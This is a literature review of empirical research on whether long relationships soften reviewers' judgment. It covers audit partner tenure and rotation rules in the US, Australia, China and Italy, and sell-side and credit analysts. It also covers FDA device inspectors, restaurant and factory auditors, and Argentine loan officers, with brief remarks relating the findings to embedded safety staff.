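Australian auditors have signed reports in their own names since the 1970s, and until 2004 the law did not limit how long a partner could keep a client. Carey and Simnett (2006), in *Audit partner tenure and audit quality*, used records from before the limit and found that partners with long tenure were less likely to give a distressed company a going-concern warning. They also found some evidence that these partners' clients more often narrowly beat a profit target, which can mean that managers adjusted their estimates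 to reach it. They found no link between long tenure and abnormal accruals.

Biswas, Carey and Fu (2025), in *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality*, note that the earlier decline appeared only after more than seven years, and only at audit firms outside the largest six. In a small firm, one client may provide much of a partner's income, and there may be no colleague with the time or standing to challenge the partner. The decline could therefore come from financial dependence or weak supervision as easily as from friendship. Some partners may also have known their struggling clients well enough to see that they would survive, so fewer warnings need not mean softer judgment. The result on profit targets counts against that last explanation, but it is the weaker of the two findings.

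Other studies of long tenure have mixed results. Gipper and colleagues cite one by Chi and Huang in which audit quality rose and then fell as a partner's tenure lengthened, and another by Chen, Lin and Lin in which it rose. Reverse causation could affect all of these studies, because where no rule forces partners out, the ones who stay may be those whose audits are going well.

### The five-year limit

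American audit partners have faced some form of rotation since the 1970s, when their professional body told them to leave a client after five years. It allowed exceptions of up to seven years, and partners could return after two years away. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made the limit stricter from 2003. The lead partner and the review partner, who checks the lead partner's work, must now leave after five years and stay away for another five.

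Australia introduced a five-year limit for audit partners in July 2004. A partner could at first return after two years, but the minimum break rose to three years in 2019 and to five at the end of 2023. In *Audit partner rotation*, Ryken, Radich and Fargher found that compulsory rotation significantly reduced the number of long-serving partners, even though many firms had already rotated partners voluntarily. The European Union lets partners stay for seven years.

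The rotation rules also removed the evidence researchers would need to judge them, because nobody since the early 2000s has been able to observe a partner's tenth consecutive year with a listed company in the United States or Australia.

### What the American regulator's files contain

American audit reports did not name the partner until 2017, but the PCAOB had been collecting the names confidentially. The board gave Gipper and colleagues access to data for 2008 to 2014, covering 17,903 yearly audits of 3,333 companies by six large firms. These companies made up 85% of the total market value of the listed companies in a standard database. No other study has followed so many American partners through their terms.

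Gipper and colleagues mostly compared each company with itself at different points in a partner's term. With only basic controls, accruals seemed to improve over the term, but the improvement disappeared once they controlled for the client's riskiness and how long the audit firm had served it. The apparent benefit of long firm tenure similarly disappeared when Zhou, Weber and Wen stopped comparing different companies.

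The table gives their results for several measures. Each change is in percentage points and is roughly estimated as four times the published yearly trend, to cover the span from a partner's first year to the fifth. The last column is an approximate 95% range.

| Measure | Average | Change, first to fifth year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of total accruals, as a share of assets | 8.9% | 0.0 | −0.3 to +0.3 |
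| Company later restated that year's accounts | 17% | −0.8 | −2.5 to +0.9 |
| Company announced a restatement that year | 6% | −2.0 | −3.1 to −0.9 |
| PCAOB inspectors found a deficiency in the audit | 34% | +2 | −5 to +9 |
| The audit firm's own inspectors found a deficiency | 26% | +1 | −5 to +7 |
| The firm's own inspectors found a major deficiency | 9% | +3 | −0.5 to +7 |

The accruals estimate is very precise, so it leaves little room for a decline of the kind that accruals can measure. Gipper and colleagues therefore argue that a lack of data does not explain why they found no effect. Inspections measure an auditor's work more directly, but the argument is much weaker for them because inspectors examined only about a tenth of the audits in each programme. The share with deficiencies could have risen by a quarter over a partner's term without the study detecting it.

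The last row is the only hint of a decline. If it is real, major deficiencies become noticeably more common by a partner's fifth year. But the result was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.093), and Gipper and colleagues mention it only in a footnote, where they advise caution. Anyone who tests about ten measures should expect about one result this strong by chance.

Going-concern warnings fell under long-serving Australian partners but did not fall over the American five-year term, even among companies that were losing cash, where such warnings matter most. The later version of the study, Gipper, Hail and Leuz's *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, also reports no evidence of declining quality.

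### Less time for more money

The lead partner's hours changed most. Lead partners spent about 15% less time on the audit in the fifth year than in the third, or roughly 45 fewer hours on a typical audit. Review partners also cut their hours, by about 8%. Fees were about 1.4% lower in a new partner's first year than in the third, and then recovered. The first-year discount was clearer in cities where audit firms competed strongly for clients, which suggests some companies used the handover to bargain.

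When outgoing partners at large clients charged more and worked fewer hours, their successors had usually begun shadowing them, so some of the lost hours had moved to the successor. The drop in hours is therefore not clear evidence of complacency. Dodgson and colleagues interviewed 20 American partners for a 2020 study, summarised by Biswas and colleagues, and found that five of the largest firms introduced the incoming partner to the client before the handover, in a role that involved no decisions.

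Shadowing preserves knowledge of the client, but it also weakens the comparison that tenure studies rely on. A partner in an official first year may already have spent months in meetings with the client's managers, and most of the junior team often stays when the partner changes. These studies therefore compare partners who know the client fairly well with partners who know it very well, and can't show how partners who are new to the client would differ from either group.

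Early departures may also make late tenure look better than it is. Gipper and colleagues counted 3,852 changes of partner within an audit firm, and 38% came before the limit. Some partners had retired, been promoted or moved office. Where the data suggested no such reason, the client was more likely to have restated its accounts, and PCAOB inspectors were more likely to have found deficiencies, in the year before the partner left. This is reverse causation, with audit problems shortening tenure.

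Clients sometimes push out a partner for being too strict, which biases the data in the other direction. KPMG removed Ronald Safran from the audit of Xerox after he challenged the company's aggressive accounting, although he later settled a case with the American markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), over his own earlier audits there. If companies often did this, more of the partners who lasted would be compliant.

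### The same question in Australia

Biswas and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 25,756 yearly records of Australian listed companies from 2004 to 2023. Their sample includes many small companies and small audit firms, which are mostly missing from the American data. After a compulsory change of partner, accruals in each of the second to fifth years did not differ significantly from those in the first. The results were similar after voluntary changes, and for both large and small audit firms. Accruals improved after the first year only at companies that had also changed their audit firm.

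This extends the American result to the kind of firm where Carey and Simnett had found a decline, but it is a weaker test than the size of the sample suggests. They saw the decline in going-concern warnings and profit targets but found nothing in accruals even after seven years, so a five-year study of accruals could easily miss the same problem. Accruals also vary far more in this sample. The average discretionary figure is 19% of assets, against 7% in the American data, and more than two-thirds of the records are for loss-making companies.

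Only 23% of partner changes within an Australian audit firm came at the five-year limit, and the average partner had served 2.35 years. Accruals were better than in the departing partner's last year from the second year after an early change, but not after a compulsory one. That fits the American evidence that some early departures follow poor audits.

### What partners do when they know who comes next

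Chinese records include the corrections that auditors required before companies published their accounts. Published accounts never show these corrections. Lennox, Wu and Zhang obtained the records for 2006 to 2010 from the Ministry of Finance and published their study in 2014. According to Biswas and colleagues, auditors made more corrections in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation, and again in the successor's first year.

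The successor's extra corrections fit the idea of a fresh look, but the departing partner's are harder to reconcile with a simple familiarity threat. By the last year, that partner has known the client longest and should be most lenient, yet they became stricter. They probably did so because a colleague was about to read the file, and an error found then would be embarrassing. Loan officers about to hand over their borrowers may feel similar pressure.

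The partner must therefore have been able to get more errors corrected in the middle of the term than they did. We can't tell from the records whether they had noticed those errors and let them pass, or started looking harder only at the end. Either way, the partner's knowledge of the client became more useful once they had a reason to use it.

Another Chinese study, *Audit partner tenure management and audit opinions* (2025), found that a considerable number of partners avoided a real handover by leaving in their fourth year, before the rule applied, and coming back one year later. In the year before they left and the first two years after they returned, these partners were less likely to issue a modified opinion (one that includes a reservation about the accounts). Their clients' reporting was getting worse at the time. The temporary replacements did no better audits than usual, perhaps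 because they expected to give the client back.

The comparison is suggestive, since all these partners worked under the same five-year rule and only some faced a lasting successor. But partners who go to such trouble to keep a client are probably unusually attached to it, or to its fees, so they may have been lenient before they thought of leaving.

In the United States, Gipper and colleagues found no comparable improvement in a partner's last year before rotation. Shadowing may explain part of the difference, because an American partner's successor often observes the audit before taking over. PCAOB inspections may also contribute, because inspectors can review the audit in any year.

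### Old errors found and new ones made

American evidence on the successor's first years appears contradictory. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017) identified partners from letters between companies and the SEC, for a sample of 568 companies, some of which had changed partners. Biswas and colleagues report that companies in this study discovered and announced more restatements after a change. They also set aside more against tax benefits they might never be able to use. Gipper and colleagues found the same rise in announcements in a much larger sample. By the rough calculation in the table, an announcement was about two percentage points more likely in a partner's first year than in the fifth, against an average of only six percent.

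Kuang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, found no general improvement in audit quality after a compulsory change of partner, and some signs of harm. They searched 1.3 million company filings from 2003 to 2019 for mentions of a partner leaving because of compulsory rotation, and ended up with 171 cases (CPA Practice Advisor, *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?*, 2020). Accounts were somewhat more likely to contain a material misstatement in the first year or two under the new partner. The increase was clearest where the audit firm was also fairly new to the client, which suggests that the change lost knowledge of the client. Kuang and colleagues urge caution because misstatements are rare and the sample is small. Companies that choose to report a change of partner may also be unusual.

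These results can all be true. An announcement in a new partner's first year usually concerns accounts that the previous partner approved, whereas Kuang and colleagues counted errors in accounts that the new partner approved. A new partner could be better at finding old errors but still let more new ones through. The first result is the best American evidence that partners leave some errors in place. It doesn't show that they do so out of sympathy, because anyone has trouble finding mistakes in their own judgments.

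Two other American studies found problems after rotation, but they depend on a doubtful assumption. Litt and colleagues (2014) reported worse accounts in the first two years under a new partner. In *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation* (2017), Sharma, Tanyi and Litt found higher fees and slower reports, even after a second or third rotation. Neither study had data on who the partner was, so the researchers assumed that after a company changed its audit firm, each partner stayed for exactly five years. The PCAOB data show how often that assumption is wrong. They also show that fees fell after a change of partner.

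In a study that Daugherty and colleagues published in 2012, American audit partners said they needed up to three years to understand a new client fully. If they are right, a partner may spend more than half of a five-year term learning about the client, which could hide any early softening of judgment.

### Changing one partner at a time, or the firm as well

Some countries require two partners to sign the audit report, and they can leave together or separately. Chang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Staggered and Simultaneous Audit Partner Rotations on Audit Quality*, compared both kinds of rotation with audits where neither partner changed. Quality was clearly lower when both partners changed at once, and there was partial evidence that it was higher when only one did. The effects were mostly in the first year, and replacing both partners did less harm when an incoming partner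 knew the industry.

When the two partners change at different times, one still knows the company while the other brings a new view, and the results suggest that this works better than replacing both at once. In the United States, Gipper and colleagues found more mixed results for joint changes. When a new lead partner arrived together with a new review partner or senior manager, audits took more hours, but companies were also more likely to announce restatements and auditors were more likely to report weak internal controls. Gipper and colleagues interpret the restatements and control reports as benefits of a fresh look. A complete change may therefore uncover more old problems while making the current audit worse.

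Italy requires audit partners to leave a client after seven years and audit firms to leave after nine. If the first partner stays for the full seven, the next can serve for at most two before the firm must leave. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, expected partners with the shorter term to put less effort into learning about the client, because they had less time to benefit from it, and found lower audit quality at those clients. These partners had little time to become attached to the client, so a limit short enough to prevent familiarity can also remove the incentive to do the audit properly.

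### The missing tenth year

A flat record over five years could mean that familiarity does auditors little harm, and that a partner would be as strict in the tenth year as in the fifth. But familiarity might also do serious harm by the tenth year if compulsory rotation didn't remove partners first. Rotation may even affect the early years, since a partner who expects a successor to inherit the files has a reason to keep them in order from the start.

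Biswas and colleagues conclude that the current policy maintains audit quality. They can't establish this, because their data include no partners who stayed longer to compare with. Gipper and colleagues are more careful, saying that a longer limit might have given similar results and that their findings do not justify compulsory rotation.

Some evidence comes from audits with no legal limit on a partner's tenure. Besides those in the old Australian records, these include audits of American charities and other non-profit bodies, although many audit firms move partners after seven years as a matter of policy. Fitzgerald, Omer and Thompson studied how often auditors of these bodies reported weak internal controls, and Gipper and colleagues describe the results as consistent with partners becoming captured by the client. Bell, Causholli and Knechel similarly found that audits of private companies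 eventually got worse, but they studied the tenure of the audit firm rather than the partner.

The signs of decline come mostly from places where partners can stay and few outsiders check their work, while the null results come from places with a rotation limit and close oversight. This makes it somewhat more likely that rotation or oversight prevents harm than that familiarity is harmless, but it doesn't show which of the two prevents it. Embedded safety staff, like other employees, don't usually have a date when someone else must take over their files, so the five-year studies are of little use for predicting how they would behave after many years in the job.

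Europe's seven-year limit already lets researchers study years six and seven. For a better test, a regulator would have to let partners at randomly chosen companies stay for ten years while the rest rotated as usual, with outside inspectors checking every audit in both groups. If deficiencies stayed level, familiarity would seem fairly harmless under that much inspection. If they rose only after year five, a five-year limit would be preventing the increase. If partners with ten-year terms were already doing worse audits in year three than those on the usual schedule, the prospect of a successor would have been keeping the latter careful.

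## Stock and credit analysts who need access to the companies they rate

A company normally has one auditor at a time, so researchers can't see how a less familiar auditor would have judged the same accounts. They can make that comparison with analysts, because several publish opinions on the same company in the same month, some after years of contact with its managers and others after very little. Researchers can also check those opinions against the profits the company later reports and whether it repays its debts.

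### Who pays for a stock analyst's opinion

A sell-side analyst works for a brokerage or an investment bank. They forecast companies' profits, set share price targets and tell investors whether to buy, hold or sell. Investors have traditionally paid for this research through the commissions on their trades. Many of the analysts' employers also earn fees from the companies themselves, for example by selling their new shares to the public.

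Managers know more about their company than any outsider, and they choose which analysts to spend time with. Since October 2000, the American rule Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") has barred companies from giving important unpublished information to selected people. But one of the researchers behind a survey of more than 700 American analysts concluded that managers still give certain analysts valuable information in private, according to IR Impact's *Inside the black box of analyst decision making* (2014).

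Analysts may go easy on a company to protect the fees their employer earns from it, to keep access to its managers, or because they feel attached to those managers. Only the last of these motives is familiarity in the strict sense.

### Banking fees and the fear of losing access

O'Brien, McNichols and Lin (2005), in *Analyst Impartiality and Investment Banking Relationships*, measured how long analysts took to downgrade a company after it sold new shares. Analysts whose own employer had banking ties to the company were slower to downgrade it from "buy" or "hold", and faster to upgrade it from "hold". The pattern held among different analysts covering the same company. It also held when the same analyst covered different companies, so an analyst's general optimism doesn't explain it.

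The company may still have chosen the bank because its analyst already liked the company, in which case the optimism came before the fee. The researchers also found that analysts without banking ties were more likely to stop covering a company, which suggests that the comparison could understate the bias. If some of these analysts stopped because they had nothing good to say, the data are missing their harshest opinions.

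In *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, Ke and Yu (2006) looked for the effect of access in American forecasts from 1983 to June 2000, before Regulation FD. They focused on forecasts that start too high and end too low, a pattern that suits managers. For example, an analyst might forecast earnings of $2.20 a share early in the year and $1.95 just before the results. If the company then earns $2.00, it seems to have beaten expectations. Executives can usually sell their own shares only after results come out, so they benefit from both the apparent success and high new forecasts for the following year.

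Analysts who followed this pattern were more accurate than others and less likely to lose their jobs. Both advantages were larger at companies where executives sold many shares or profits were hard to predict. They also appeared at brokerages with no investment bank, so banking fees can't be the whole explanation. Ke and Yu conclude that analysts used biased forecasts to please managers, who rewarded them with private information. They cite supporting evidence from Chen and Matsumoto, who found that before Regulation FD, but not after it, analysts who upgraded a company became more accurate relative to those who downgraded it.

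Part of the link with accuracy may come from the definitions. Ke and Yu counted a final forecast as pessimistic if it was at or below the actual profit, so a perfect last forecast fits the pattern. That alone can't explain their result, because analysts whose forecasts were low all year would have benefited from the same definition.

If they are right, an analyst can bias a forecast and still end up more accurate than an honest colleague, because companies give the biased analyst more information. A reviewer's accuracy is therefore poor evidence of independence. Ke and Yu also warn researchers against studying only analysts who have lasted several years, since the less biased ones tend to drop out. If honest analysts leave early, long service could appear to cause bias even if nobody's judgment changed.

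### Favours after bad news

*Sociopolitical Dynamics in Relations Between Top Managers and Security Analysts* (Westphal and Clement, 2008) is the best-known study of personal ties. Westphal and Clement surveyed about 1,800 stock analysts and hundreds of executives in the early 2000s, according to a Financial Times report reproduced in *Stupid Executive Tricks* (Emmanuel, 2007). They also interviewed some of the respondents. In the version they presented in 2007, 63% of analysts said they had received some kind of favour from an executive, IBTimes reported.

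The most common favour, which nearly a third of the analysts mentioned, was an introduction to an executive at another company. Career advice and offers to meet the analyst's clients were the next most common. Some executives helped analysts get into private clubs. Favours became more frequent as a company's profits fell further short of expectations and executives had more reason to fear a downgrade.

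Analysts who had received two favours were 50% less likely than their colleagues to downgrade the company after poor results. This figure is relative, so if 20% of the other analysts downgraded a company, about 10% of those who had received two favours would have done so. The effect is in the same direction as in the laboratory evidence on reciprocity, but these recipients were professionals with reputations to lose.

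This is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would be, because executives chose whom to help. They may have picked analysts who already liked the company and would not have downgraded it anyway, or the ones most likely to turn against it, which would hide part of the effect. Some favours also give analysts useful information. An analyst who talks to a rival company's chief executive may learn that the whole industry had a bad quarter, and reasonably leave the rating alone. A policy analyst at the CFA Institute, which sets a code of ethics for the profession, told IBTimes something similar about introductions to suppliers. Help with joining a club provides no such information, but the 50% figure combines both kinds of favour.

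Westphal and Clement also found that executives punished analysts who downgraded their companies by doing them fewer favours and giving them less personal access. This retaliation seemed to deter other analysts from giving negative ratings. If so, even analysts who had no relationship with the executive became more lenient, and comparing favoured analysts with the rest would miss that part of the harm.

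The surveys date from around the time of a $1.4 billion settlement in 2002 and 2003, in which large investment banks agreed to reform their research. Favours may be less common now. One health-care analyst told IBTimes in 2007 that analysts were much less cosy with managers than before, and that there was "no love lost" between her and several of the management teams she covered.

### Old classmates and shareholders

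*Sell‐Side School Ties* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2010) compared each analyst's recommendations on companies where they shared a university with a senior executive against their recommendations on companies where they did not. The recommendations with a school tie did better by up to 6.60% a year. If personal ties mainly made analysts lenient, investors who followed those recommendations should have done badly.

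The advantage was 9.36% a year before Regulation FD and close to zero afterwards. In Britain, which didn't change its disclosure rules this way, it stayed large throughout. This comparison makes it fairly likely that American executives had been telling their old classmates things that other analysts didn't hear, and that the rule largely stopped them. Much of the benefit of closeness in this case was therefore an unfair advantage over other investors.

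Cohen and colleagues' result need not conflict with Westphal and Clement's. An analyst who makes fewer downgrades may still give good advice on balance if the friendship that delays a downgrade also brings early news. Cohen and colleagues measured only the combined effect, so their near-zero result after the rule could still include some leniency. A shared university is also a loose tie, since many of the pairs may never have met.

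*Analysts' stock ownership and stock recommendations* (Chan, Lin and colleagues, 2018) found a similar mixture among analysts who own shares in a company they cover. They put more effort into covering the company and made more informative recommendations, but their share price targets were more optimistic. According to freewritings.law (2018), the data came from the reports of 74 firms between 2003 and 2012, and the owners tended to be more experienced and to have been more accurate in the past. Their better recommendations may therefore partly reflect their experience and skill. Their optimism may also have come before they bought the shares, since people buy shares that they expect to rise.

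Owning shares seems to have made these analysts work harder without making them neutral, which is relevant to safety staff who hold equity in their employers. Chan and colleagues also report that 56% of the owners got rid of their shares while still advising investors to buy, possibly in breach of the rules. Investment banks were banning such holdings during those years, so some analysts may have sold to comply with a ban rather than because they privately doubted their own advice.

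### Credit analysts compared on the same company

None of these studies separates how long an analyst has known a company from how long the analyst has been in the job. *Does rating analyst subjectivity affect corporate debt pricing?* (Fracassi, Petry and Tate, 2016) separates the two for credit analysts, who judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. Their ratings run from AAA down to D, in steps called notches.

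The three major rating agencies are Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch, and the companies they rate usually pay them. An agency assigns a small team, which meets the company's managers and proposes a rating, and a committee then votes on it. Analysts talk to managers often and have considerable discretion. Until 2010, Regulation FD exempted the agencies, so managers could tell credit analysts things that they were not allowed to tell stock analysts. If closeness gives reviewers useful knowledge, credit analysts were well placed to gain it.

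Fracassi and colleagues collected 44,829 rating announcements on 1,721 American companies between 2000 and 2011 and matched them to the analysts who signed the reports. They then compared analysts at different agencies who rated the same company in the same quarter. In simplified form, their model is:

rating = company in that quarter + agency + analyst + error

The first term accounts for everything about the company that all its analysts face, such as its debts, size and the state of its industry. The second accounts for one agency being stricter than another in general. What remains reflects the analyst. Suppose that in the same spring an analyst who has followed a retailer for six years rates it BBB+, while an analyst at another agency who started covering it last year rates it BBB. The retailer is the same, so its finances can't explain the difference. One such pair proves nothing, but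 Fracassi and colleagues had 22,827 quarterly ratings by analysts whose backgrounds they knew.

They defined optimism as how many notches an analyst's rating was above the average of the other analysts' ratings. To score accuracy, they checked whether the company's credit spread, the extra interest that investors demand for lending to it, rose or fell over the next three years. If the spread rose by 100 basis points (one percentage point), an analyst who had been one notch more optimistic than the others scored −100, and one who had been one notch more pessimistic scored +100.

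| One more year of | Change in optimism, in notches | Change in accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst covering this company | +0.11 | −13 |
| The analyst working at the agency | −0.03 | +4 |
| The analyst covering the industry | 0.00 (not significant) | +7 (not significant) |
| The agency rating this company | +0.01 (not significant) | −3 (weakly significant) |

Analysts who had covered a company for longer were more optimistic about it and less accurate, while analysts with more years at the agency were stricter and more accurate. About 3.3 extra years covering a company cancelled out the accuracy advantage associated with a business degree.

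The effect on any one rating is modest. Increasing coverage from three months to nearly four and a half years would raise a rating by a little under half a notch. The average analyst had covered the company for two years, and nine out of ten for less than four and a half. Few can have stayed close to ten years, so the data provide little evidence about very long relationships.

A second test of accuracy gave weaker results. It used a Moody's score that is 0 if ratings are no better than chance at picking out companies that later default, and 1 if they are perfect. Over a one-year horizon, the score was 0.66 for the quarter of ratings with the shortest analyst coverage and 0.52 for the quarter with the longest. Over horizons of two to five years, the gap shrank to between 0.04 and 0.07 and was not significant at the 5% level. The groups of ratings cover different companies, so this test lacks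 the main strength of the study's design.

### Familiarity or experience

Most audit studies would struggle to isolate the effect of time with one client, because a partner who stays with a client also gains general experience while the client's finances change. Fracassi and colleagues could observe a second opinion directly, and many of their analysts had long experience but had only recently taken over the company they were rating. The two kinds of tenure had opposite results, which suggests that the problem lies in the relationship with one company and not in age, boredom or length of career.

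The results also help to rule out some explanations based on money. If an agency had gone easy on its old customers to keep their fees, ratings should have become more generous the longer it had rated a company, whoever the analyst was, but they hardly did. Fracassi and colleagues also considered whether analysts stop trying to impress their employer as the years pass, but then ratings should also have changed with an analyst's years at the agency. It is harder to rule out that analysts hope for a job at a company they rate. Fracassi and colleagues cite research by Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia in which analysts who later joined a company they had rated tended to rate it more favourably before they left.

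Fracassi and colleagues suggest that relationships may lead to leniency without any ulterior motive, or that long contact may create an "illusion of knowledge", in which analysts become more confident but not more accurate. The second explanation doesn't require the analyst to like anyone at the company. The loss of accuracy was larger at companies that are hard for outsiders to assess. This held for all five measures of that difficulty, but only the difference between young and old companies was statistically significant.

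Habit is also a possible cause. These analysts mostly erred in the company's favour, which suggests sympathy, but credit spreads in the sample tended to rise over the following three years. An analyst who leaves last year's rating in place will look too optimistic when companies' credit is getting worse and too strict when it is improving.

The most serious doubt is that lenient analysts may keep companies longer. Kisgen, Nickerson and colleagues (2018), in *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, traced 177 analysts at Moody's between 2002 and 2011. They found that after a downgrade, a company was about 50% more likely to have a new analyst the following year, even when they excluded cases where the old analyst had left Moody's. If agencies move strict analysts in this way, those with long coverage will mostly be lenient, whether or not familiarity has softened anyone.

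This is reverse causation, and comparing analysts in the same quarter doesn't remove it. Executives at two agencies told Fracassi and colleagues that new companies mostly went to whichever analyst in the sector had time, but that doesn't explain how coverage ends. A better test would follow each analyst and company from the start of their relationship, as Zhou, Weber and Wen did for audit firms.

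Selection probably doesn't explain everything. Kisgen and colleagues found that Moody's rewarded accuracy, but that analysts who made more downgrades than the median analyst, relative to Standard & Poor's, were about 30% less likely to be promoted or otherwise do well. If the agencies had been driving out their strict analysts, those with the longest careers should have been the most lenient, but Fracassi and colleagues found that they were stricter. It is therefore fairly likely that long coverage of one company goes with softer ratings. It is plausible, but less certain, that the relationship with the company causes them.

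### Shared politics without acquaintance

An analyst may also favour a chief executive who shares their political views, even if the two have never met. To test this, Duchin and Lee (2026), in *Forecasting in a Polarized World*, used American voter-registration records to identify analysts and chief executives as Democrats, Republicans or supporters of other parties. They then compared profit forecasts for the same company in the same year.

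Analysts' forecasts were 9% to 10% lower, relative to the median forecast, when the analyst and the chief executive belonged to different political parties. Individual analysts were also more pessimistic about companies whose chief executive belonged to another party than about the other companies they covered. Forecasts became more pessimistic after a company appointed a chief executive from the opposite party, but the previous chief executive's politics made no difference. The bias therefore concerned the current leader rather than the company, whereas social identity theory predicts loyalty to a whole organisation.

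Duchin and Lee used a language model to study what chief executives said on calls with analysts. Analysts whose party differed from the chief executive's reacted more strongly to bad news about the company and less strongly to gloomy remarks about the wider economy. Duchin and Lee argue that analysts' own politics shape their view of the economy, and so affect how they interpret what a manager tells them. The analysts didn't need to know how the chief executive voted for this to happen. This would be a difference in judgment rather than an effort to return a favour or protect access.

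The data on analysts' political parties are rough because the forecast database gives only a surname and first initial. Duchin and Lee matched these names to LinkedIn profiles and then to voter records, and dropped analysts whose possible matches belonged to different parties. They probably still assigned some analysts to the wrong party. If those errors were random, they would make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

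Stock analysts from a different party than a company's leaders made forecast errors 12% to 15% larger than analysts from the same party, so their extra pessimism did not correct for other analysts' leniency. Among credit analysts, however, the more favourable judgments were less accurate. A favourable opinion alone therefore does not show that closeness has damaged a reviewer's judgment, and choosing reviewers who disagree with a company's leaders could make reviews both harsher and less accurate.

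## Repeat inspectors, bank examiners, loan officers and grant reviewers

A stock or credit analyst's employer often earns money from the companies the analyst judges. A government inspector's agency usually doesn't depend on any one plant for income, so if her verdicts get worse over repeat visits, economic bonding is an unlikely reason. Researchers can also check the verdicts of inspectors, lenders and grant reviewers against later outcomes, such as whether a product failed, a borrower repaid or other scientists cited the work.

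### Return visits to medical-device plants

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends investigators to medical device plants to look for problems such as an unvalidated test method or an outdated risk file. Between 2000 and 2006, 45% of inspection verdicts called for no action, 39% for voluntary corrections and 16% for official action.

Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, compared 4,767 of these inspections with 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants. The verdict from an investigator's first visit to a plant reliably predicted whether recalls would follow, but later verdicts stopped being reliable predictors as the same investigator kept returning.

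Recalls also became more frequent, whatever the inspector's verdict. Compared with the rate after an investigator's first visit to a plant, the recall rate was 21% higher after the second visit and 57% higher after the third. The 57% figure is shaky because the appendix by Ball and colleagues lists only 171 third visits, less than 4% of the total, compared with 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits.

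Investigators didn't give fewer serious verdicts on return visits. But an alert investigator should give more of them if a plant is becoming riskier, so steady verdicts could still mean that investigators were noticing less. Ball said in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017) that the findings suggest complacency among inspectors. Siemsen said instead, in the INFORMS press release *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), that familiarity may allow the plant to relax its standards. Managers who learn that an investigator always reads the sterilisation records and never the supplier files can neglect the supplier files, even if the investigator dislikes those managers.

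According to the appendix, the investigator had also made the previous inspection in 73% of return visits. Recalls rose with these back-to-back visits, but not when a colleague had inspected the plant in between. This fits habit better than affection, because a friendship with the managers would probably survive one visit by a colleague, but an investigator might rely less on her own last report once she has someone else's to read. However, recalls were about 40% lower with the spaced visits, by a rough calculation from the published coefficients. One colleague's visit is unlikely to make a plant that much safer, so the plants in these 423 spaced visits probably differed in other ways.

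The FDA might also send the same investigator back to plants it is already worried about. Ball and colleagues found no sign that earlier verdicts affected who returned, and their main result held when they compared each investigator's visits with one another. But return visits were more common at plants whose devices needed the strictest kind of approval, and the adjustments for this may be incomplete.

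Earlier research on repeat inspections mostly counted violations. In Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*, Ball said recalls are a better test, because a plant with fewer violations may simply have improved. But companies start most device recalls themselves, so the number of recalls depends partly on how willing they are to admit a fault.

Ball and colleagues estimated that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, for an extra $800,000 in travel. This estimate assumes that return visits cause the recalls. They considered barring investigators from ever visiting the same plant twice, or only from making consecutive visits. If the tentative evidence about spaced visits is right, the milder rule would avoid the problem and let investigators keep using what they know about a plant.

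### Restaurants and clothing factories

Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found a similar pattern in Florida restaurants. After they adjusted for differences in inspectors' strictness, a new inspector reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. They attribute the difference mainly to inspectors paying more attention on their first visit to a restaurant. Improvement at the restaurants can't easily explain it, since the new inspector came later and still found more.

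Big clothing, toy and electronics brands hire private "social auditors" to check their suppliers' factories for child labour, blocked fire exits and unpaid wages. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 of these audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. Teams reported 4% fewer violations when at least one member had audited the factory before, an average of 6.2 per audit instead of 6.5.

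To isolate this effect, Short and colleagues had to account for factories fixing problems between audits. Auditors found almost one violation fewer at a factory's second audit than at its first, and nearly three fewer at its fourth, regardless of who did the audit. Returning auditors are more common at later audits, so in a simple comparison much of this improvement would have looked like an effect of familiarity. Short and colleagues therefore compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for the number of earlier audits. Managers at the auditing company also told the researchers that they assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, not by strictness.

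The 4% difference is small beside some others in the same data. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, and mixed-gender teams reported 7% more than all-male teams. Teams with more years at the auditing company also reported more violations, although each extra year added less. Credit analysts showed the same contrast between time covering one company and time in the job, which makes it more likely that the problem comes from returning to the same place.

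Nobody rechecked the factories, so some of the violations that returning auditors left out may not have been real. For example, an auditor who knows a building may recognise that a locked door isn't an emergency exit, and so not report it. Short and colleagues say they can't identify what made returning auditors report less. They suggest that these auditors may look again at what they noticed last time, and may come to see things as the managers do. Several managers in the industry had a practical reason to send the same auditor back, because someone who knows the site and its staff finishes sooner.

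### Loan officers with a successor on the way

In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) used the internal records of a large multinational bank in Argentina to study loan officers who had to judge their own past decisions. Each officer looked after several small and medium-sized companies. She recommended how much to lend to a company, then each month rated its chances of repaying from 1 (safest) to 5. If the company got into trouble, a bad rating might suggest that she had handled the company badly.

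The bank's policy recommended that no officer keep a company for more than three years, so the chance of a handover jumped at the end of the third year. That date depended on when the relationship had begun, not on how the company was doing. Companies that defaulted often went to a specialist, so comparing all handovers would have been misleading. The study's final version appeared in 2010.

Hertzberg and colleagues compared a loan officer's ratings of a company with those other banks gave it in a public register, to see whether the officer's view or the company itself had changed. Over the first two years, the officer's ratings became more optimistic than the other banks' and worse at predicting default. In the third year, the optimism disappeared. After allowing for the other banks' ratings, companies the officer rated 2 were no more likely to default than companies rated 1 at the end of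 the second year, but 28 percentage points more likely at the end of the third year.

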